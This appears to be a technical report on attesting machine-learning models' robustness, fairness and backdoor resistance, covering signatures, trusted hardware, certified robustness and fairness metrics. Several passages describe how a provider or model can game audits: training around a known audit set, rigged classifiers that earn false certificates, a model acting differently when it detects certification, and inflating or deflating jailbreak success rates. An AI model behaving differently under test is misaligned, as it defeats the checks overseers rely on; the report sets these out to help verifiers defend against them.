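# Property attestation for machine-learning models: signed evidence of robustness, fairness and backdoor resistance

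## What a property attestation claims

A property attestation is a signed, checkable statement that a machine-learning model or dataset has a particular property, measured by a stated procedure. The prover is the party making the statement, usually the company that built the model. The verifier is the party deciding whether to rely on it, such as a customer, auditor or regulator. Attestation matters most when the prover will not let the verifier inspect everything, because the model is a trade secret or the training data contain personal records.

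A bank buys a classifier that approves or refuses loan applications. The provider claims that the model is robust, fair and free of backdoors. Robust here means that a trivial change to an application, such as a few pounds more in the income field, does not flip the decision. Fair here means that the model refuses men and women at nearly the same rate. A backdoor is hidden behaviour planted in a model that appears only on inputs the planter can produce, such as an odd combination of entries that always wins approval. The bank cannot confirm any of these claims by looking at the model file, which is a long list of numbers.

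### Model cards and the provider's word

The bank would normally get a model card, a one- or two-page document that accompanies a released model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed model cards in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2018). A card gives the model's version and intended use, the metrics and decision thresholds, the evaluation data, and results broken down by group, with confidence intervals where possible. Their sample card for a model that detects smiles in celebrity photographs lists four error rates by age and gender, each with a 95% interval.

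Such a card would answer many of the bank's questions if the bank could believe it. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a card's accuracy "relies on the integrity of the creator(s)". They doubted that anyone could soon standardize cards well enough to prevent misleading results, deliberate or not, and recommended outside audits alongside the cards.

Readers must still take most published results on the reporter's word. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) gathered about 102,000 results on 5,816 models. For 98.2% of model-benchmark pairs (a benchmark is a standard test with a scoring rule), only one party had reported anything, so readers had no second figure to compare. About 96.5% of the results lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. Where several organizations had reported the same metric, their figures differed by more than the study's 5%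 threshold in about half the cases. These gaps need not mean dishonesty, since differences in set-up also change scores, but a reader with only one figure cannot tell which is the cause.

### Signing, and three kinds of claim

An obvious improvement is for the provider to sign the card. Signing relies on a cryptographic hash function, which computes a digest, or short fingerprint, of a file. Changing any bit of the file will almost certainly change the digest. Under the standard from NIST, the US standards institute, a hash function is secure only if nobody can feasibly find two different messages with the same digest. A model usually consists of several files, but a digest of the list of their digests can represent them all.

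A digital signature is a value that the signer computes from a message using a secret key. Anyone can check it with the matching public key. According to NIST's *Digital Signatures*, it gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody modified it afterwards. The signer also cannot easily disown the signature later, which would help the bank in a dispute.

Neither assurance means that what the provider signed is true. If the provider invents a fairness figure and signs it, the bank holds a false statement with a valid signature.

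The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry project hosted by the standards body OASIS, builds on signatures all the same. CoSAI's *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025) divides the claims that a party can sign about a model into three categories:

- An integrity claim ties model X to a digest. With it the bank can check that the file it received is the file the provider released.
- A provenance claim ties model X to a process and its inputs: this training program, run on these loan records.
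- A generic property claim has the form "model X has property P, as attested by identity A". The provider's statements about robustness, fairness and backdoors all belong here.

Integrity and provenance claims were first made about ordinary software, where companies have long needed to know that a program is genuine and what went into it. Only the property claim describes how the model behaves. A biased classifier can pass an integrity check, and a complete record of its training does not give the rate at which it rejects women. Provenance can indirectly help explain behaviour, for example when an auditor finds a bias and traces it to a dataset.

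In CoSAI's scheme, a claim about a model is made "as attested by identity A", so the bank's belief in the claim depends on its trust in the signer. The bank decides in advance whose claims it will accept, checks the signature, and then believes the content. If the claim turns out to be false, the bank trusts that signer less in future. This takes little work and creates accountability, but the signer is penalized only if someone discovers the falsehood, and by then the bank has already used the model. CoSAI acknowledges that signing by itself guarantees neither fairness nor robustness, though it can bind claims about them to the model in a tamper-proof card.

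Two sites that publish model evaluation results use "verified" to mean different things. Hugging Face's *Evaluation Results*, the documentation for a widely used model-sharing site, requires only a dataset, a task and a value for each score. A "verified" badge there also requires a valid token showing that the evaluation ran on Hugging Face's own computing service, so the badge is evidence that someone ran a test. On the public site that Reuel and colleagues built, the checkmark described in Evaluation Cards' *Get a verified checkmark* means that the results came through the submitting organization's own account. This is evidence of who sent the results, but not that anyone measured them.

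Signed results can also mislead by omission. InfoQ (2026) reported that other users can propose scores for a model on Hugging Face, but its authors can close those proposals or hide the results. Signing each favourable result would not reveal an unfavourable one that the provider left out.

### The parts of a property claim

A bank cannot check a claim as loose as "The model is fair, signed by the provider." A usable property claim needs six parts, which the table illustrates for the loan classifier with invented figures. The measure is the demographic parity gap, here the difference between two groups' refusal rates.

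| Part | Entry for the loan classifier |
|---|---|
| Model's digest | Fingerprint of the full set of model files |
| Property and threshold | Demographic parity gap between men and women below 5 percentage points |
| Measuring code | Digest of the program that computes the refusal rates |
| Audit set (the data used for the measurement) | Digest of a file of 2,000 past applications, 1,000 from men and 1,000 from women |
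| Result with its uncertainty | Refusal rates of 27% and 30%, a gap of 3 points; 95% interval from about −1 to 7 |
| Signer | The provider, or an auditor it hired |

If any entry is missing, the claim becomes easy to satisfy or impossible to check. Without the model's digest, the provider can test one model and deliver another. Without the threshold, the provider can call any result fair, and without the measuring code, nobody can check whether the program dropped incomplete applications before counting. The audit set needs a digest too, or the provider could swap in applicants on whom the model does well.

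Uncertainty is the part of a claim most easily left out. If a provider measures a 3-point gap in refusal rates with 1,000 applicants in each group, the true gap could plausibly be 7 points, which is above a threshold of 5. At the same refusal rates, the provider would need about 4,000 applicants in each group to bring the top of the interval just under 5. *Laminator* (Duddu, Järvinen and colleagues, 2024) describes a system that measures models inside trusted hardware. For a fairness result, the system signs the model's digest, the test set's digest and the fairness figure, but no interval. To calculate one, a verifier also needs the group sizes and rates.

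### What the verifier has to ask

With a complete claim in hand, the bank still has five things to find out:

1. Did anyone really run the measurement?
2. Did they run it on this model?
3. Were the data suitable?
4. Does the number support the property?
5. Does the property still hold for the model in use?

A provider can type a number into a card without testing anything. One safeguard is a trusted execution environment (TEE), an isolated area of a processor that the rest of the machine, including its operating system, cannot read or alter. A TEE can sign a report containing a digest of the code it loaded, along with data that code supplies, such as a refusal gap. If the digest matches a measuring program that the bank has examined, the bank knows which program produced the figure. The bank must then trust the chip's maker, but it no longer has to take the provider's word for the calculation.

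A zero-knowledge proof achieves a similar result using mathematics. It shows cryptographically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The provider could prove that its model's refusal gap on a given audit set is below 5 points without disclosing the model's weights, the numbers that determine its decisions.

The bank needs to know that the attestation covers the model making its decisions. If the bank has the model's files, it can compute their digest and compare it with the one in the attestation. If the provider keeps the model and returns only decisions, the attestation can instead use a commitment, which is a value that binds the provider to one model without revealing it. The provider cannot feasibly open the same commitment later to show a different model. *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* (Luck, Franzese-McLaughlin and colleagues, 2026) describes the process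 for an insurance company, and the same steps apply to the bank. The provider commits to a model, proves the audit result for that model, and then sends each decision with a proof that the committed model produced it.

**Suitable data.** All of these mechanisms can work correctly on unsuitable data. Luck and colleagues built a model that passed an audit with over 99% accuracy and then scored below 30% on fresh samples from the same source. They knew the audit set beforehand and designed the training data around it, without breaking the cryptography. For the bank, suitable data must also resemble its own applicants, and data from another country or decade may not. A trusted outside party can certify that a dataset suits a purpose, as Duddu and colleagues suggest, but that certificate records the certifier's judgement, which a processor cannot make.

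A proof that a figure was computed correctly does not establish that the model has the property the provider claims. Whether the figure supports that claim depends on the property and the test. Equal refusal rates meet only one of several definitions of fairness, and a model could refuse men and women equally often while making far more mistakes about one group. A clean backdoor scan shows only that a particular search found nothing.

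**The model in use.** A model can change while keeping the same name. Mitchell and colleagues compared two versions of a system for detecting toxic comments. The first performed badly on text containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and the later version treated such terms more equitably. A claim about either version would mislead someone using the other. The bank can detect such a change if it checks the model's digest at the right time. CoSAI advises checking immediately before use, ideally just before the model loads into memory.

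An attestation that covers only the system's starting state cannot detect attacks that happen after launch. A University of Waterloo thesis, *Towards Auditable Properties of Machine Learning Systems*, points to attacks in which someone loads a malicious set of weights or corrupts the weights in memory once the system is running.

Digests, signatures, commitments, TEEs and zero-knowledge proofs can establish that a statement is authentic, meaning that a particular party made it about a particular model after running a particular program. They do not establish that the measurement supports the conclusion, and the bank needs both before it relies on the claim.

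### Where the term comes from

Property attestation grew out of criticism of how computers proved to one another what software they were running. In the early 2000s the Trusted Computing Group, an industry consortium, specified a security chip for ordinary computers. As a computer starts, each piece of software records in the chip a digest of the next piece before running it. The chip signs the record, and a remote verifier compares it with configurations it already accepts.

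Poritz, Schunter and colleagues (2004), in *Property Attestation*, called checking a machine's program files, or binaries, "binary attestation" and raised three objections to it. A verifier would have to know the digests of every acceptable combination of software, the machine's owner would disclose everything running on it, and the check would favour particular vendors' products over equally secure rivals. Sadeghi and Stüble raised similar concerns the same year in *Property-based Attestation for Computing Platforms*. They warned that content companies could shut out Linux users, and that a routine update could lock owners out of their own data by changing the configuration, even if the machine was no less secure.

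In both proposals, the verifier would learn whether a machine has the required security property without learning its exact configuration. This requires a link between configurations and properties, which a trusted party could provide by certifying that a given configuration has the property.

*Attesting Distributional Properties of Training Data for Machine Learning* (Duddu, Das and colleagues, 2023) applied the idea to models and introduced the term "ML property attestation". It covered the make-up of a training set, such as whether the proportion of women matches a figure a regulator requires. The prover keeps the data secret, and the verifier trains a second classifier to infer the proportion from the weights of the model's first layer. When that inference is not reliable enough, the two sides use a slower cryptographic protocol. Laminator extended attestation to accuracy, fairness and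 robustness, and *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) extended it to large generative models, including operations such as fine-tuning and chat sessions.

Machine learning made properties harder to evaluate. Sadeghi and Stüble set aside the question of how to evaluate a platform's properties, which was workable for computers because a certifier could examine one configuration of an operating system and the result would apply to every machine that ran it. A newly trained loan classifier has a digest that no certifier has seen before, so someone has to measure that model itself.

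## Measuring robustness: proved bounds and attack tests

A claim that a model is robust can rest on a certificate or on an attack test. A certificate is a proof that no change to an input within a stated distance, called the certified radius, alters the model's prediction. An attack test uses a program to search for a change that alters the prediction. The model's robust accuracy is the share of inputs it still classifies correctly under the attack.

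Suppose the bank tries both methods on 1,000 past loans with known outcomes, and the classifier gets 850 right. An attack finds small changes that flip 150 of those correct decisions, leaving 700, so robust accuracy is 70%. A certification tool then proves that no small change can flip 600 of the remaining 700. Certified accuracy, the share of inputs with a correct and certified prediction, is therefore 60%. The true share of robust, correct decisions lies between 60% and 70%, because the attack did not flip the other 100 and the tool did not certify them. A stronger attack could lower the 70% figure, and a better certification tool could raise the 60% figure.

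The provider usually chooses the tool, so the direction of the error matters. A weak certification tool only lowers the provider's score, but a weak attack inflates it, because one attack's failure doesn't show that a stronger attack would also fail. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, noted that stronger attacks had broken many defences that once looked robust.

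Both measurements need a definition of distance. The ℓ2 distance is the straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to each field. The ℓ∞ distance is the largest change to any single field. On images whose pixel values run from 0 to 1, an ℓ2 radius of 1 lets an attacker change one pixel value by its full range, or 1,000 pixel values by about 3% of the range each.

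### Randomized smoothing

Cohen and colleagues' method works with any classifier, because it needs only the classifier's answers. It turns the original, or base, classifier into a smoothed classifier, which returns the class that the base classifier gives most often on randomly disturbed copies of the input. To certify one input, the provider follows five steps:

1. Choose a noise level σ (sigma), the standard deviation of the Gaussian, or bell-curve, noise.
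2. Run the base classifier on a small batch of noisy copies, say 100, and take the most frequent class as the candidate.
3. Run it on a large fresh batch, say 100,000, and count how many copies get the candidate class.
4. From that count, compute p, a lower confidence bound on the probability that a noisy copy gets the candidate class. At an error rate α of 0.001, p comes out too high in at most one run in 1,000.
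5. If p is above one half, report the radius R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise report no certificate.

Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the normal distribution, converts a share into a number of standard deviations, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33. If σ is 0.5 and the model labels about 99,100 of 100,000 noisy copies of a loan application "approve", then p is 0.99 and the certified radius is 0.5 × 2.33, or about 1.16. If it labeled the same share of only 1,000 copies "approve", p would drop to about 0.978 and the radius to about 1.0.

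The formula comes from a worst-case argument. When an attacker shifts the application by a distance d, its noisy copies shift too, and the share that gets "approve" may fall. Cohen and colleagues worked out how far it can fall for any base classifier. The worst case is a classifier with a flat boundary perpendicular to the shift, for which the share falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ). Here Φ converts standard deviations back into a share. With p = 0.99 and σ = 0.5, at least 63% of the copies still get "approve" after a shift of 1.0. At 1.16 the share can fall to half, so the certified radius R is 1.16. Nobody can certify a larger radius from p alone, because some base classifier with the same p gives a different majority answer just outside R.

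The number of samples puts a ceiling on the radius. Even if every one of n noisy copies gets the same class, the bound p can be no higher than α^(1/n), so a perfectly stable classifier still gets a finite radius. At σ = 0.5 and α = 0.001 the ceilings are:

| Noisy copies, all in agreement | Highest possible p | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.933 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 0.9931 | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 0.99931 | 1.60 |
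| 100,000 | 0.999931 | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.9999931 | 2.17 |

Each tenfold increase in the number of noisy copies raises the ceiling on the radius by less than the one before. The error rate α matters much less than the number of copies: with 100,000 copies, tightening α from one in 1,000 to one in a million lowers the ceiling only from 1.91 to 1.82. A provider that wants a much larger radius has to add more noise, which lowers accuracy. On ImageNet, a set of photographs in 1,000 classes, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5, 37% at radius 1 and 12% at radius 3. The smoothed classifier was right on 67% of unaltered images at the noise level that worked best for radius 0.5, and on 44% at the level that worked best for radius 3.

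The certificate covers only the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier. The bank could easily miss the difference, because both use the same weights and their model files have the same digest. If the provider certifies the smoothed version and then deploys the base model on its own, the digest will still match but the certificate will not apply. Smoothing also takes more computation per decision. In the 2019 experiments, certifying one ImageNet photograph took 110 seconds. Predicting without a certificate took 0.15 seconds with 100 noisy copies, but the procedure declined to answer on 12% of images. With 10,000 copies, it declined on 1%. A bank would need a rule for applications on which its classifier gives no answer, particularly since an attacker can deliberately cause this by slightly changing an input until the vote is nearly tied.

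A certificate also applies to only one input, so a new applicant has none until someone runs the procedure on that application. Certified accuracy at a stated radius describes a whole dataset, but it is evidence about future applicants only to the extent that they resemble those in the audit set. It also has sampling error. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so a result near 50% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points either way. The error rate α applies to each input separately, so the chance that at least one of 500 certificates is false could be as high as 39%, although one false certificate hardly changes the overall percentage.

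The useful radius for the loan classifier is the size of change that should not affect the decision, such as a few extra pounds of income. Choosing it is a judgement about lending, and a larger radius can be worse. If the bank scales each field by its standard deviation, a radius of 1.16 means that raising an applicant's income by just over one standard deviation does not change the decision. A lender would normally want income to count for more than that. Fields with only two values, such as whether the applicant owns a home, need separate treatment because they have no small changes.

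### Deterministic verification

Other tools prove robustness for the network itself, without adding noise or allowing for an error rate. They are called verifiers in the literature, but this report uses "verification tools" to distinguish them from the bank.

Bound propagation is the approach that needs the least computation. The tool starts with the range each input field may take and works out, layer by layer, the range each neuron can reach. Suppose a neuron computes twice the scaled income minus the scaled debt. If income lies between 0.9 and 1.1 and debt between 0.4 and 0.6, the result lies between 1.2 and 1.8. If approval needs a score above 1, every application in that range gets approved. In real networks, the ranges widen over many layers. When a later neuron subtracts one quantity from another and both rise with income, simple bounds pair the highest value of one with the lowest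 value of the other, a combination no applicant can produce. The tool may then fail to prove that a robust decision is robust, but any proof it produces is correct, at least in exact arithmetic.

Complete search removes the slack in these bounds by splitting the problem into cases. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero. When a neuron's input could be either positive or negative, the tool treats each possibility as a separate case and computes tighter bounds for it. Given enough time, it either proves the property or finds an input that breaks it. Each split can double the number of cases, so tools run with a time limit and sometimes stop without an answer.

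A yearly competition tests these tools on common hardware. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, reported that the best performers combined bound propagation with case-splitting and ran on graphics processors. The networks ranged from aircraft collision-avoidance controllers with 300 neurons to an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Some problems for that classifier allow a change to only one pixel, which is far easier to check than a change to the whole image. The competition's two image transformers had only two or three layers. Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are hard to verify, so the designers had cut these two down.

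A provider can also design the network to be easy to certify. The Lipschitz constant limits how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. If the score for "approve" leads the score for "refuse" by 0.6, and that lead can shrink by at most 2 for each unit of ℓ2 change in the input, then no change smaller than 0.3 can flip the decision. For an ordinary deep network, the provable constant is usually so large that the guaranteed distance is too small to be useful, so designers build every layer to keep the constant small. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) describes a decade of such designs, in which computing a certificate takes no more computation than running the model once.

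*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) scaled this approach to two billion parameters. Its layers use matrices that rotate or reflect their input without stretching it, so stacking 32 layers does not loosen the bound. This is by far the largest model with deterministic certificates in these works, but the provider must train a special model from the start. Smoothing can be applied to existing models. In 2025, *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* applied it to BEiT large, a pretrained image classifier with 88.6% ordinary accuracy, by putting a second model in front to remove the noise.

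### Certified accuracy in current work

The best certified accuracies are still well below ordinary accuracy, and they fall quickly as the radius grows. CIFAR-10 in the table is a set of small photographs in ten classes.

| Work | Dataset | Radius | Ordinary accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, 512 million parameters | CIFAR-10 | 36/255, ℓ2 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| Same model | CIFAR-10 | 108/255, ℓ2 | 92.7% | 55.8% |
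| Ladner and colleagues, seven-layer network | CIFAR-10 | 2/255, ℓ∞ | 83.5% | 66.0% |
| Same design, trained for a larger radius | CIFAR-10 | 8/255, ℓ∞ | 57.2% | 35.5% |
| Hu and colleagues, 2 billion parameters | ImageNet | 36/255, ℓ2 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| Same design, trained for a larger radius | ImageNet | 1, ℓ2 | 41.0% | 22.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues, smoothing, 2019 | ImageNet | 1, ℓ2 | 57% | 37% |

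A reader cannot rank the ℓ2 rows against the ℓ∞ rows. An ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 lets every pixel value in a CIFAR-10 image change by up to two steps out of 255, for a total ℓ2 distance of up to about 0.43. An ℓ2 radius of 36/255 limits that distance to about 0.14 but lets a single value change by 36 steps, so neither radius covers all the changes the other allows.

Even with figures from 2019, smoothing still has a clear lead on ImageNet at radius 1, but it has a small probability of error and makes the model much slower. It has improved since then. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to handle the denoiser's mistakes and reports new best certified accuracy on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

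Certified accuracy also depends on how long the provider lets the tool run. At radius 2/255 on CIFAR-10, Ladner and colleagues compared the seven-layer network in the table with a wider version of it, giving the winning tool 1,000 seconds per image. The wider network had lower certified accuracy, 60.3% against 66.0%, but the tool ran out of time on 14.3% of its images, compared with 6.6% of the narrower one's. If all of those undecided images were counted as robust, the wider network would be ahead, at 74.6% against 72.6%. The results therefore do not settle which network is more robust, although someone who saw only the certified figures would conclude that the narrower one is.

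### Rounding errors

The proofs behind all these certificates use real numbers, but computers use floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round away the rest. In the common 32-bit format, adding 1 to 100 million gives 100 million. The order of additions can also change the result. A program can therefore print a wrong certificate even when the theorem is right, either because the program rounded the radius up or because the deployed model computes something slightly different from the model in the proof.

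Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022), in *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, searched for inputs just inside the reported radius that changed the model's answer. No such inputs would exist if the certificates were sound. They tested an ordinarily trained network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. Their attack found 9,671 altered images, and an exact solver wrongly certified 1,531 of them, or 16%. A leading bound-propagation tool wrongly certified 2.6% on a much smaller network. The attack succeeded against smoothing on up to 21% of images.

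Those rates may be too high, because the attackers also measured distance in floating-point arithmetic, and rounding can make an altered image seem closer to the original than it is. Jin and colleagues also ran a stricter test on linear classifiers, counting a success only if the true distance was certain to be within the radius. The highest success rate on digit images then fell from 23% to 0.16%, though it should have been zero.

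Subtracting a small safety margin from every radius does not solve the problem, because rounding error grows with the number of fields and operations. Jin and colleagues built a linear classifier that they could still attack after subtracting 0.1 from the radius. They fixed this with interval arithmetic, in which the program keeps a lower and an upper limit for every number, rounds them outwards at each step, and reports the lower limit of the radius. Attacks on random linear classifiers then failed every time.

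Floating-point rounding can also make smoothing certify a radius that is too large. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic*, showed that rounding leaves traces in a noisy number from which a classifier can often tell the original number. The smoothing theorem relies on the noise hiding it. They built a classifier for a single number that had a certified radius of 1.26 around a point, although an input only 0.8 away got a different answer. They then built one that sorted 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images into two groups with 100% certified accuracy at radius 3, even though every image had an altered version within distance 1 that changed the answer.

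Voráček and Hein sketched how a company could exploit this by combining the rigged classifier with an ordinary one. The combined model would receive fake certificates on a leaked test set and behave normally on everything else. They compared this to carmakers whose software detected a laboratory emissions test. The trick works only if the company knows the audit set in advance. Luck and colleagues also relied on knowing the audit set when they passed an audit without breaking its cryptography.

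The repair has little effect on speed or certified accuracy for images, whose pixels take only 256 values. Instead of adding noise to a pixel and rounding, the program picks the noisy whole number directly, using exact probabilities worked out beforehand, so no trace of the original survives. With one batch of noise reused for all images, the repair raised the time to certify a CIFAR-10 image from 9.82 to 9.87 seconds. Certified accuracy on 500 images changed by at most 0.4 percentage points. On the rigged one-number example, the certified radius fell to the correct value of 0.6. Voráček and Hein's method extends to other inputs with a fixed set of values, which would include incomes in whole pounds. They also point out that smoothing requires the base classifier to answer each query independently. A model that can count its queries could give one answer during certification and another afterwards,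 so the measuring program has to ensure that the model keeps no memory between runs.

How much rounding errors matter depends on whether the provider is honest. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier with a formal proof of correctness. On three ordinarily trained image models, he could break certificates only at radii of about two millionths or less. At the radii people use in practice, he found no counterexamples for certified test images. He then altered the weights to magnify rounding errors enormously while reducing accuracy by less than two percentage points. With the altered weights, he found false certificates for 24 of 9,549 ordinary test images of handwritten digits and for 370, or 7.9%, on CIFAR-10. The search was incomplete, so the real numbers may be higher. An honest provider's certificates are therefore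 probably safe from rounding errors in practice, but a bank asks for an attestation because it does not want to assume that the provider is honest.

Murray's own certifier, which handles simple fully connected networks, calculates how far rounding could move the outputs and requires the winning class to lead by that much more. It rejected every certificate he had refuted and took milliseconds per input on an ordinary processor. It lost a noticeable number of certificates only on CIFAR-10. The underlying theory has a machine-checked proof, but the program he ran does not. No comparable check exists yet for the billion-parameter models of Hu and colleagues, which train in a 16-bit format where rounding is much coarser.

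A certificate can also fail because the deployed model computes its results differently from the model in the proof. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, proved that bounds that are correct for a model computed in exact real numbers need not hold for the deployed one, whose results can vary with numerical precision, hardware and the order of operations. Every verification tool they tested missed harmful behaviour that appeared only under particular settings. A certificate should therefore name the precision, software and hardware with which the model will run. Quantization changes the weights, so the original certificate does not automatically apply to the quantized model. Checking the program's code would address the problem more directly, but according to *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), general software-checking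 tools do not scale to large networks.

Verification tools also have ordinary bugs. In the 2026 competition, the winning tool solved 3,164 problems and gave one answer the organizers counted as wrong. The fourth-placed tool solved 2,637 and had 94 wrong answers, including cases where it failed to supply a required counterexample. For most problems, nobody knows the right answer in advance, so the organizers notice a false proof only when another tool finds a valid counterexample. They hope eventually to require tools to output a proof that a separate, simpler program can check. That would suit attestation because the bank could check the proof instead of trusting the tool.

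### Language models

Testers usually measure a chatbot's robustness against a list of named attacks. They take requests that the model should refuse, rewrite them with known tricks, and record how often the model complies, which is called the attack success rate. Like robust accuracy, this rate doesn't measure resistance to attacks outside the list, and it depends on several choices that a provider can make in its own favour.

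The number of times a tester tries each prompt can greatly change the measured attack success rate, because a chatbot can answer the same prompt differently each time. If a prompt gets a harmful reply in 5% of attempts, and the attempts are independent, a tester who tries once has a 5% chance of recording a success. A tester who counts any success has a 40% chance with 10 tries and a 92% chance with 50, even though the model is the same. Similarly, counting a request as broken if any of several attacks succeeds can raise the rate but not lower it.

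The tester also needs a judge, either a person or another model, to decide whether a reply is harmful. Suppose that 2% of replies are harmful and the judge catches all of them, but also flags 5% of harmless replies. The reported rate will be 6.9%, more than three times the true rate. A judge that misses harmful replies pushes the reported rate down. The tester therefore has to measure the judge's error rates. Two success rates are comparable only if the requests, attacks, number of tries, sampling settings and judge were the same.

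Certificates are harder to define for text than for images. Gaussian noise can be added to a pixel's value but not to a word, and changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. The proofs above also apply to models that choose among a few classes, while a chatbot produces free text.

The text problems in the 2026 competition show what a workable certificate looks like. They use small classifiers with a single hidden layer of 128 neurons, which detect, for example, whether a user is asking if they are talking to a machine. A language model turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers for the classifier. The designers generated rewordings of a sentence, drew the smallest box that contained all their number lists, and had the tools try to prove that the classifier gives the same answer everywhere in the box. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a rewording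 that nobody generated may fall outside the box. Such a classifier could screen requests before they reach a chatbot, but its certificate would not cover the chatbot.

### What a robustness claim must state

A robustness claim needs more detail than the general six-part form in the previous section, and the details depend on the type of measurement.

| Field | Certificate | Attack test |
|---|---|---|
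| System | Model's digest; for smoothing, also the noise level and the number of noisy copies per decision | Model's digest, plus any filters or standing instructions around it |
| Allowed changes | Distance measure, radius, scaling of the fields, and which fields may change | The same, or for a chatbot the set of requests and permitted rewritings |
| Method | Tool and version, with its time limit or its sample count and error rate | Attacks and versions, tries per input, and the judge with its error rates |
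| Arithmetic | Precision, software and hardware of the deployed model, and whether the proof allows for rounding | Precision, software and hardware used in the test |
| Randomness | Who chose the random seed, and when | The same, plus the chatbot's sampling settings |
| Result | Numbers of inputs certified, broken and undecided, with an interval for the certified accuracy | Successes for each attack and for all attacks together, with an interval |

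A dishonest provider could exploit the random seed, the number from which a program generates its noise. The error rate of one in 1,000 holds for a single run. A provider that certified the same input 1,000 times with different seeds and kept the largest radius could have up to a 63% chance of a false certificate. To prevent this, either the bank should supply the seed, or the provider should commit to one before seeing any results.

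The provider should keep the result for every input as well as the total. If the bank or its auditor can run the model, it can then recheck a random sample of the results. If 5% of the certificates are false, a sample of 60 will include at least one of them about 95% of the time, and checking it takes a small fraction of the work of repeating the whole measurement.

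## Measuring fairness: which metric, on whom, and with what error

A robustness certificate covers one input at a time, but most fairness claims compare groups. The result depends on which metric the provider compares, who counts as a member of each group, and how many people the audit set contains.

### Four definitions

In the formulas below, Pr(approve | woman) means the share of women whom the loan classifier approves.

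- The demographic parity gap is |Pr(approve | man) − Pr(approve | woman)|. It takes no account of who repays.
- Equalized odds compares people with the same outcome. It requires Pr(approve | man, repays) = Pr(approve | woman, repays), and the same equality for people who default. The approval rate among repayers is the true positive rate, and among defaulters it is the false positive rate.
- Calibration within groups concerns the score behind the decision. It requires Pr(repays | score s, man) = Pr(repays | score s, woman) = s for every score s. If the score is calibrated, 80% of the men who score 0.8 repay, and so do 80% of the women.
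- Local individual fairness concerns one applicant, x. It requires f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ with d(x, x′) ≤ ε, where f is the model's decision and d measures how much two applicants differ in ways that should matter for a loan.

Local individual fairness resembles a certified radius, except that the distance d normally ignores sex, so changing an applicant's sex must not change the decision. Some auditors instead compare each applicant with their nearest neighbours, the most similar applicants in a dataset. In *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits* (2026), small changes to the inputs altered who those neighbours were, and so changed the audit results. Results based on the worst neighbour changed more than results based on the median.

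A named metric, such as the equalized odds gap, can have several formulas. Suppose men's and women's approval rates differ by 6 points among repayers and 2 points among defaulters. *Same Model, Different People* (Zhang and Chu, 2026) takes the larger difference, which gives a gap of 6 points. *Fairness Transferability Subject to Bounded Distribution Shift* (Chen, Raab and colleagues, 2022) adds the two, which gives 8. *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness* (Ganesh, Chang and colleagues, 2023) averages them, which gives 4. If the maximum allowed gap is 5 points, the model passes only when the differences are averaged.

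### Why the definitions conflict

Suppose that 80% of male applicants and 70% of female applicants would repay (the groups' base rates). A classifier that approves 80% of repayers and 30% of defaulters in both groups satisfies equalized odds. It approves 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 30% = 70% of men and 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 30% = 65% of women, so the demographic parity gap is 5 percentage points.

When equalized odds holds, the parity gap equals the difference in base rates times the difference between the true and false positive rates, here 0.10 × 0.50. The gap is zero only if the base rates are equal or if the model approves defaulters as often as repayers, and such a model would be useless to a lender.

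For a similar reason, calibration conflicts with equal treatment of people with the same outcome. Suppose that in both groups, repayers have an average score of a and defaulters have an average score of b. If the score is calibrated, each group's average score equals its base rate p, so p = a × p + b × (1 − p). This rearranges to p/(1 − p) = b/(1 − a). The right-hand side is the same for men and women, so their base rates must be the same, unless the score is perfect and gives every repayer 1 and every defaulter 0. A calibrated score can still happen to give equal error rates at one cut-off.

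Local individual fairness can conflict with demographic parity. If women in the audit set have lower incomes on average, a model that treats applicants with equal incomes equally will tend to approve women at a lower rate than men. Closing the gap may require a lower cut-off for women, and then a man and a woman with identical finances can get different decisions.

A provider and a regulator can disagree about whether a model is fair and both be right, if they use different definitions of fairness. A fairness claim therefore has to name its metric to be checkable, even when a cryptographic system such as FairProof, OATH or FairZK proves the calculation.

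### Sampling error

Suppose the provider claims a demographic parity gap below 10 percentage points. In its audit set, the model approves 60% of the 1,600 men and 52% of the 400 women. The measured gap is 8 points, so the claim seems to hold.

The standard error of the gap is √(0.60 × 0.40/1,600 + 0.52 × 0.48/400), or about 2.8 points. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from about 2.5 to 13.5 points, so the data are compatible with a gap well above 10 points. If both groups were ten times as large and the approval rates stayed the same, the interval would run from 6.3 to 9.7 points and the claim would pass.

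Most of the uncertainty comes from the smaller group. Adding 14,400 men and no women would barely help, because the interval would still run from about 3 to 13. A provider limited to 2,000 records would do better to sample 1,000 men and 1,000 women, which narrows the interval to between 3.7 and 12.3.

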